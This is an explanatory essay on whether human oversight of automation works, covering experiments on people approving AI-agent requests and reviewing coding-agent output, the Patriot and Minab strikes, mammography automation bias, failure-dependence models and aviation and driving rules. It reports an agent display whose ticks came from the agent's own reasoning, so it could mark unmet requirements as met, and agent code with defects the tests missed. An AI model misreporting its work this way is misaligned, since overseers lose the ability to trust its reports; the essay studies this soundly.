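Some harmful requests look innocent because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", but has already copied the raw invoices into that file. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

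| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

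Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals but doubled the time people took. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people would probably be less suspicious at work, where such requests are rare.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied programmers checking finished work. Thirty-six people each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who succeeded spent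 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with failed tests, but one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people monitor automation worse when its reliability is constant than when it varies.

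Clearer displays can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a technology company a display that listed an agent's assumptions and ticked off each requirement. The employees found errors faster than with an ordinary log, but their overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, against 3.6 with the log. The ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a mistaken agent could tick a requirement it had not met.

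In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army faced a version of this problem in 2003, when its Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, but Patriot had to work in crowded skies.

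In March, Patriot classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide while monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

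Commanders then added a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone readied them. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare. But because the system was still in automatic mode, readying the launchers amounted to approving a launch. One fired, and with no missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

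An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had a personal stake in this explanation, but the British findings on training support it. *Machine Failing* (2024) emphasizes how the military buys and develops its software more.

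Hawley also writes that for about 20 years such systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, decision-makers considered the requirement met by "a warm body at the system's control station".

### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children.

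The reports broadly agree that the target information was out of date. The site had once been part of a military base, and a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Reports on the Minab school strike in Iran disagree about what the people reviewing the target could have known. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt it. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Those warnings were built into the targeting platform. If both accounts are right,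 the reviewers lacked current information about the school but had been warned that what they had might be out of date.

AI's role is also in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

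Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The New York Times writes that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike (The Next Web, 2026).

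The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. No public account establishes who approved the target, how long they spent on it or what was on their screen. "A human decided" could therefore mean that someone carefully reviewed bad information or that someone clicked to approve the target without reviewing it.

### What the pace of strikes implies

Newsweek (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each target could have been reviewed for longer than that, because teams can work in parallel. Fifty teams working around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each target, while five teams would have about seven. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets weeks or years before the war.

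Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions, but AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. How well people can make those decisions depends partly on which work the AI takes over. Reviewers could have more time to think if it speeds up data gathering, but they have less information to base their judgment on if it replaces their own checks.

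The pace does limit review. An hour of fresh checking for each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 teams working for 24 hours without a break. To work out the actual time per target, an investigator would need the number of reviewers and the dates they checked each target. At Minab, an extra hour would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a newer image.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. These include systems for hiring and credit scoring, but the Act excludes purely military ones. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. It must also let them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself.

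Being aware of a bias does not remove it, just as reminders and training did not stop every driver on the Swedish test track from hitting the obstacle. Article 14 asks for awareness, but it also makes developers responsible for building a system that people can oversee. How much this achieves will depend on what regulators accept as effective.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, 2026).

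*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that most rely on people to do things that research suggests they cannot, such as reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies may also do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and to blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

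The experiments with agents support part of this criticism. People did stop some harmful actions, but how many they stopped depended heavily on what they could see and how often they had to decide. A rule that merely requires a human reviewer doesn't specify either condition. Green would instead require agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. They could, for example, plant errors among the system's recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch.

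## Whether a human can be counted as an independent safeguard

Designers who count on a human backup often have to guess the conditional failure probability, the chance that the person fails given that the automation has failed.

### Multiplying two failures

The chance of both failing is a product:

P(both fail) = P(automation fails) × P(human fails, given that the automation has failed)

Suppose a machine fails once every 10,000 hours, and each failure causes an accident unless the operator steps in. In a million hours, it fails 100 times. If the operator misses 1% of the failures, there will be one accident, but if the operator actually misses 30%, there will be 30.

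The usual mistake is to use a 1% miss rate measured under the wrong conditions, such as across all hazards in a test or when people do the job by hand. The relevant rate is how often a person who has been supervising a machine misses the cases the machine got wrong. A rate near 30% is plausible. On the Swedish test track, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle that their car had not reacted to.

Checking the guess against operating experience takes a long time. To be 95% confident that operators miss fewer than 1 failure in 100, an engineer would need to see them catch about 300 in a row. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours of operation. Even showing that the miss rate is below 30% takes nine catches in a row, or 90,000 hours.

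### Why the same cases defeat both

Two safeguards can fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, even if neither affects the other. Software engineers found this when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to make it more reliable. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how often such versions fail on the same input. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. In experiments with real programs, the versions' failures were also highly dependent.

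The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine looking for cancer on X-rays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine cancers in ten are easy to see and one in ten is hard. The person and the machine each miss 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Both miss the same cancer in 0.25% of easy cases (5% of 5%) and about 30% of hard cases (55% of 55%). That comes to 3.25% of all cancers, compared with the 1% you would get by multiplying 10% by 10%. The extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate, a measure of how much difficulty differs between cases. If every cancer were equally hard to see, the variance would be zero and multiplication would give the right answer.

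In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to find the same cases hard. It is negative if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the pair is then more reliable than two independent safeguards would be. In the cancer example, suppose the person instead misses 11% of the cancers that are easy for the machine but only 1% of those that are hard for it. The person still misses 10% overall, but now only 0.55% of cancers are missed by both.

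The best argument for a human backup is that people and machines often have difficulty with different things. Uber's software could not settle on what a woman pushing a bicycle was, but a driver looking at her would have known. However, the models assume that the versions don't affect one another, and a machine does affect the person who supervises it.

### Three sources of dependence

A shared cause can disable both safeguards at once, as a false sensor reading did on the 737 MAX. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance for aircraft manufacturers issued in August 2024, includes sensors that supply several systems in its list of shared causes to look for. It also treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

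The person also depends on the automation when it supplies or hides information they need, as when the Boeing 747-SP's autopilot masked the loss of engine power. Even an alert and skilled person can fail for this reason.

Finally, operators check a system less and get less practice when it runs reliably for a long time. An operator's miss rate measured when the system is new will therefore go out of date, and it may rise as engineers make the system more reliable.

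An engineer can find many shared causes of failure by tracing sensors, power supplies and software, but this will not reveal how much people rely on the machine's output. To measure this, researchers have to give people the same cases with and without the output, and test them again after months of use to detect slow changes.

### Measuring dependence in breast screening

Breast screening is well suited to such tests because researchers can show many readers the same X-rays (mammograms) and later find out which patients had cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied a program that marked suspicious areas. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the program's marks, and 19 others judged the same sets without them. Thirty of the sets contained cancer. The researchers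 had deliberately included 20 cancers that the program had missed, either marking only the wrong place or marking nothing.

| Cancers | Recalled by readers without the program | Recalled by readers with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Program marked the cancer (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Program marked only the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Program marked nothing (9) | 46% | 21% |

Readers who worked without the program missed 10% of the cancers it had found and 43% of those it had missed. They never saw its marks, so the gap comes from some cancers being hard for both the program and people to detect. Readers who did see the marks missed 61% of the cancers the program had missed, and this higher rate suggests that the program also influenced them.

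After consulting six experienced readers, Alberdi and colleagues judged that six of these 30 cancers were probably impossible to see. With those six excluded, readers working unaided missed 38% of the cancers that the program missed, and readers using the program missed 53%, so both effects remain.

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the program also found fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, or this group may have been less inclined to recall patients. But the gap was much larger where the program had marked nothing, which a general reluctance to recall does not easily explain.

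Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching early when they saw no marks, while others noticed something odd but dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Readers had some reason to trust an unmarked image. The program placed an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false alarms, so the absence of marks could be more informative than their presence. Readers also had little chance to realise that the program performed worse on this set. It missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in an earlier trial, but four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the proportion was the same.

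That earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, had found no significant effect of the program on readers' average performance, but an average can hide help on some cases and harm on others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* because they thought common assessment methods could miss such effects.

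A newer study avoids the problem of comparing different people. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers judge 60 cases unaided, then judge them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median miss rate rose from 29% unaided to 61% with the AI, although they had a median of 14 years' experience.

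All the readers used the AI second, so something else about the second session may have contributed. They also cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged (39%, up from 21%), which meant going against its advice. Perhaps they had become less willing to recall anyone without strong evidence. Eye-tracking showed them looking at slightly fewer points per second on the cancers the AI missed (0.44, down from 0.47). *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, treats this drop as the explanation for the missed cancers, but a change this small seems unlikely to account for most of them.

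*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
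|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study had no comparison with unaided reading, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the 12 cases may have been harder to rate anyway. Choosing the wrong category is also less serious than missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can be similar. Readers in a 2026 study from Milan followed deliberately wrong AI advice less often, in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

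All these test sets contained far more cancers and machine errors than real screening does, so they give poor estimates of miss rates in a clinic. They are still good evidence against assuming that a human is an independent safeguard there.

### Formulas for dependence

Nuclear engineers can adjust human error rates for linked failures using THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a handbook published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst starts with N, the chance that a person gets an action wrong when nothing else affects it. The analyst then chooses one of five formulas based on how strongly the action depends on the one before. The last column below combines the results for an N of 1% with the failure rate of the earlier machine, which fails 100 times in a million hours.

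| Dependence | Formula | Chance of error if N = 1% | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Even low dependence makes accidents six times as frequent, and it leaves little to gain from improving the operator. Cutting N from 1% to 0.1% would reduce accidents tenfold under zero dependence, but under low dependence it lowers the chance of error only from 6% to 5.1%. An employer would then prevent more accidents by reducing the operator's dependence on the machine than by training the operator to make fewer mistakes in general.

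The formulas look more exact than they are. Yang and Park point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's developers chose the strength of each level without supporting data. The method also describes how one human action affects the next, so applying it to a person backing up a machine goes beyond its purpose. It is useful here because it makes the analyst explicitly choose a level of dependence instead of assuming zero by default.

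Chemical plants generally use a simpler rule, layer-of-protection analysis. Engineers list the safeguards against an accident and give each one credit for reducing the risk. They credit an operator's response to an alarm only if the alarm does not rely on the equipment that failed first, and the operator has a clear signal, a written and practised procedure, and enough time to carry it out. Even then, analysts commonly assume that the operator will fail one time in ten. With that figure, the machine above would have ten accidents per million hours instead of one.

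These conditions guard fairly well against shared causes of failure, but less well against the loss of skill over years of uneventful operation. An operator with a separate alarm and a written procedure can still be badly out of practice.

### Crediting pilots

Aircraft manufacturers do not have to estimate how often pilots will make errors. The FAA said in its 2024 guidance that it does not consider such numerical estimates feasible. A manufacturer may instead take credit for the crew's response to a system failure if an evaluation shows that pilots can deal with it without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The manufacturer can then treat the system failure as less severe, and the rules allow less severe failures to happen more often.

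The FAA's position is reasonable, because a precise-looking number based on guesswork could be worse than none. The danger is that manufacturers may treat a plausible crew response as certain in their calculations. The FAA tries to prevent this in its guidance by telling them to consider what would happen if the crew acted late or not at all, and by warning them not to use pilots as a substitute for sound design.

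Applying that test strictly to MCAS might have changed the aircraft's design. A Boeing pilot had judged the result of a slow crew response "catastrophic", and US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. A system that read only one sensor would have been hard to defend unless Boeing could count on the crew to respond quickly.

### The NTSB's recommendations and what followed

The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess 737 MAX failures where Boeing had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider all the alerts pilots might face at once. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing would have to improve the design, procedures or training. The NTSB wanted the same for all other US airliner types, and asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

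Under two more recommendations, the FAA would develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then write those methods into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The last two recommendations would set standards for displays that help pilots find the most urgent problem, and require that the displays be installed.

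Congress acted on several of these points in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, and the FAA (2021) said it would carry out all the 737 MAX recommendations together with that law. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner must show that it has used realistic pilot response times, based on test data or other technical validation. This requirement applies only after the FAA has issued certain regulations. A neighbouring section requires new designs to have an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their actions, but exempts applications made before 27 December 2020. It also sets separate deadlines for safety improvements to the 737 MAX, counted from the approval of the 737-10, its largest version.

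The FAA has been slower to change the methods themselves. An expert committee advised it to require manufacturers to analyse combinations of failures and the skills crews can be expected to have. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate existing regulations, policy and industry standards. Its *System Safety Assessments* rule (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing failures across an aircraft's systems, and the guidance on crediting pilots came out alongside it. In 2026 the FAA proposed a wider revision of its airliner design rules, partly in response to NTSB recommendations.

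Manufacturers have done some of the work on methods through their trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), which sent regulators a procedure for predicting crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). A later problem is choosing which pilots to test, and GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* acknowledges that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing a representative set. A response time measured with test pilots could be accurate but still give a regulator little idea of how quickly an ordinary crew would respond on a bad day.

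### Whether a dependent safeguard is worth having

An operator who is not independent of the automation can still be worth keeping. The operator who misses 30% of failures still prevents 70 accidents in every million hours, though preventing 99 would be better. The readers in Taib's study caught 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, and those women would have gone undiagnosed if the AI had worked alone.

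Designers may accept too unreliable a machine if they overestimate how often the operator will catch its failures. Suppose a company will accept one accident per million hours. If it assumes the operator misses 1% of failures, it can settle for a machine that fails once in 10,000 hours. If the operator actually misses 30%, it needs a machine that fails only about once in 300,000 hours. If the company would have built that better machine had it known the true rate, overestimating the operator has made the system more dangerous.

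Operators can also cause accidents by intervening wrongly. If a machine fails 100 times in a million hours and the operator catches 70 of those failures, the operator makes the system safer as long as wrong interventions cause fewer than 70 accidents. If engineers improve the machine until it fails once in a million hours, the same operator prevents at most 0.7 accidents in that time, and even one harmful intervention outweighs the benefit. Engineers therefore have to reassess whether a human backup is worth having as the machine improves.

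In breast screening, hospitals normally add AI to human readers who are already there, so it should help them find more cancers than it causes them to miss. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten and, as in Taib's study, readers' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. Readers would then miss about three more cancers in every 100. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise detection of the other 90 by nearly four percentage points. Taib's test set was much harsher than this example, because the AI had missed 14 of its 40 cancers.

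Some studies do find a net benefit from AI. According to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, twelve radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women were more accurate overall with AI, although their average detection and false-alarm rates did not clearly change. Pesapane describes another study in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists at detecting cancer.

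A hospital could try to keep the benefit while making its readers more independent. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own judgement before opening the AI's output. But Alberdi's readers had received much the same instruction in the earlier trial, which suggests that the instruction alone may not be enough.

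## Trials of remedies: monitoring, training and automatic fallback

If telling operators to judge for themselves is not enough, employers and designers can monitor them to restore their attention, train them differently to restore their skill, make the machine easier to understand so that they know more about it, or let it handle the emergency itself to give them more time. Researchers have tested some of these remedies much better than others.

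### Checking that drivers are paying attention

Cars with partial automation monitor their drivers in several ways. A torque sensor in the steering system registers turning force, so the driver has to nudge the wheel, not just hold it. A capacitive sensor registers touch, as a phone screen does. A camera can track the driver's head and eyes, so it can detect someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel.

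Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to such checks. They lent 14 drivers a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot relied on torque sensing. If it detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it flashed a reminder on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car sounded tones, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

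| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders only, per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its warnings. They received fewer escalated warnings but more first reminders. Around these reminders, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than at the start. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

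The torque sensor did not reliably detect even whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. About half of the first reminders appeared when the driver was already touching the wheel. Drivers silenced at least 3% of all reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that strong safeguards can shape behaviour, and the fall in escalated warnings supports this. The evidence on lockouts is weaker, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study also had no comparison group driving without reminders, and it examined behaviour only around the time of the reminders, so it cannot show whether they made whole trips safer. Reminders do not work on everyone. In one of the three groups of Volvo drivers that IIHS followed, people were distracted more than 30% of the time they used partial automation, and this did not improve over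 the month.

Camera monitoring closes some of these loopholes, but a camera records only where people look, not what they have understood. Many of the drivers who watched the road on the Swedish test track and still hit the obstacle would probably have registered as attentive, as would many of those in the Leeds simulator who looked at hazards early but reacted late.

### The 2023 Tesla recall

In its December 2023 recall, Tesla sent its cars new software meant to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the software keeps drivers attentive.

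NHTSA soon doubted that the update had fixed the problem. Its staff tested cars with the driver-facing camera covered and found that the warnings began no sooner or later after the update than before, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports. At least 20 updated cars had also crashed. The agency objected that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed by drivers, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

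The 20 crashes are weak evidence either way, because a crash rate can't be calculated without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. The covered-camera test is more informative, although it examines only one condition. A driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera, so a system that reacts no sooner when its camera is blocked does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Training for stalls and surprises

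After the Air France 447 investigation, regulators tried to fill the gaps it had exposed. A 2013 US rule, which took full effect in 2019, requires airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and other upsets, and to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable. In 2015, European regulators proposed training pilots to prevent and recover from loss of control. The FAA has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

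These policies address weaknesses that studies have found in pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots with more recent landings flew more accurately, which supports giving pilots more practice, but their study did not test a hand-flying policy. Practising stalls also does not guarantee that pilots will be ready for one. In Landman's stall experiment, pilots who had practised recoveries within the hour still followed the procedure less well when the stall surprised them.

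In 2018 Landman's team tested a way to make practice more useful without making it longer. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, and in each run an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew each time what would go wrong and mostly repeated the same few runs. The other ten started each pair of runs knowing only that something would fail. The researchers also mixed up the types of failure for this second group and varied the timing, wind and side affected.

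All 20 pilots then faced a combination of failures they had not practised. One engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and the rudder later became much less effective. When one engine produces more thrust than the other, the aircraft tends to turn and roll. The controls are too weak to stop this below about 80 knots, and more power from the good engine makes it worse. The pilots therefore had to land fast or use little power.

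Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the second group lost control in the air. Three in that group had wrongly added power when the aircraft stopped responding to the controls.

This is a large difference for such a small experiment, but the training may not have made pilots better at handling surprise in general. The two groups did about equally well in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which they had not practised. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, a principle they could then apply to a new problem. All the tests took place soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

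### Routines for startled pilots

Another approach is to teach pilots a short routine for collecting themselves. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) tested one called COOL. The pilot calms down by taking a deep breath and relaxing, observes the instruments and reads them out, outlines the problem, and leads by choosing a plan and carrying it out. The study compared twelve airline pilots who learned the routine with twelve who did not. Each then flew four simulated emergencies alone, and the researchers checked their actions against a list of good responses.

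| Average share of good responses | Pilots with the routine | Pilots without it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the aircraft at once | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Making safe decisions afterwards | 60% | 34% |

The routine improved decisions, such as landing without full flaps when the flaps had jammed on one side. But it did not help pilots work out what was wrong, and it made their first responses worse. In one scenario, cargo slid towards the tail and pitched the nose up violently. Of the eight pilots who let the nose rise too far and whose recordings survived, five began reading out the instruments before they had recovered. One took a deep breath and announced the pitch and bank while the stall warning was sounding. The researchers had told all the pilots that flying the aircraft came first, and they suggest that being in an experiment may have made the pilots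 unusually keen to try the routine.

Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, tested a simpler routine that puts flying first: aviate, breathe, check. In the cargo scenario, pilots rated it more useful than an earlier group had rated COOL, but it had no significant effect on performance among the 25 pilots tested. After the cargo moved, two of the 13 pilots using the routine mistakenly chose full flaps, compared with five of the 12 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other scenario, the two groups made this mistake about equally often. The simpler routine may have avoided the harm COOL caused, but the experiment does not show that it kept COOL's benefit.

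Pilots often like these routines, but their approval is a poor measure of whether the routines work. In *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), pilots rated a similar technique 8.3 out of 10, but their task was to carry it out properly, not to make the best decisions. *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019) reports that only seven of 38 pilots used a method when Landman's group tried it in ordinary airline training.

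In the most recent study, *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 239 pilots whose airline teaches such a method for use on real flights. Most felt better prepared, and 39% had used the method in a real event. Some had not used it because they felt an urge to act quickly, and others found it hard to fit into emergencies such as an upset. The method is therefore hardest to use when it would help most, which Vlaskamp and colleagues call the "startle paradox". One reason may be that remembering a routine takes attention, and Chen and colleagues found that startled pilots process information more slowly.

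Even a good routine takes effect only after the first few seconds. On Air France 447, the nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. A routine might have helped the crew reconsider during the following minute, but it probably would not have prevented the first pull on the stick.

### Showing people what the automation is doing

Training gives operators general knowledge of a system, but they also need to know what it is doing now. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A car could warn early that the lane markings ahead are unclear, or slow down noticeably as its sensors detect less, instead of driving normally until it disengages. It could also report the cause when it hands over control; the Air France crew never received such a message.

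Early warnings have the best evidence. On a test track, none of the drivers who received one hit the hazard. Telling people about a system's limits in advance is less reliable. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of research, found that many drivers overestimate what such systems can do. In Sweden, some drivers hit an obstacle even after training about objects the car would not detect.

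The evidence for visible degradation is indirect. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation better when its reliability varied, and programmers caught more hidden defects just after a task with failed tests. Both results suggest that people check more when they see signs of weakness. Designers would not want to make a reliable machine worse to get this effect, but they can make its existing difficulties visible to operators.

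The experiments on AI agents offer some evidence that naming causes helps. When the display explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as when it gave only a short description. But they needed about half a minute to decide, and a driver heading for a barrier has only seconds.

A message can also distract drivers from the road. In Mueller's study, drivers spent about 77% of their time looking at the road just before a first reminder but only 56% while it was showing, because it appeared on the central screen. A display near the driver's line of sight might work better, but the study did not compare positions. The lockout message was also not clear to everyone. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds of a lockout.

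A display cannot show a limit that the system has not detected, which is why the Swedish test cars gave no warning. A system can sometimes detect a fault by comparing sensors, as the 737 MAX could have done with its two angle-of-attack readings. But when a camera misses an object, the system may have no other reading to compare.

### Giving drivers ten seconds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) deals with time directly. It sets conditions for approving Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

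The driver can look away while the system is on but must remain available. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control. Otherwise, it warns the driver and must ask them to take over within another 15 seconds.

This request is called a transition demand. The car must also issue one if it detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle, and the warning must grow stronger within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and any film or game on its built-in screen stops. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds before beginning a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may stop in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, on the hard shoulder.

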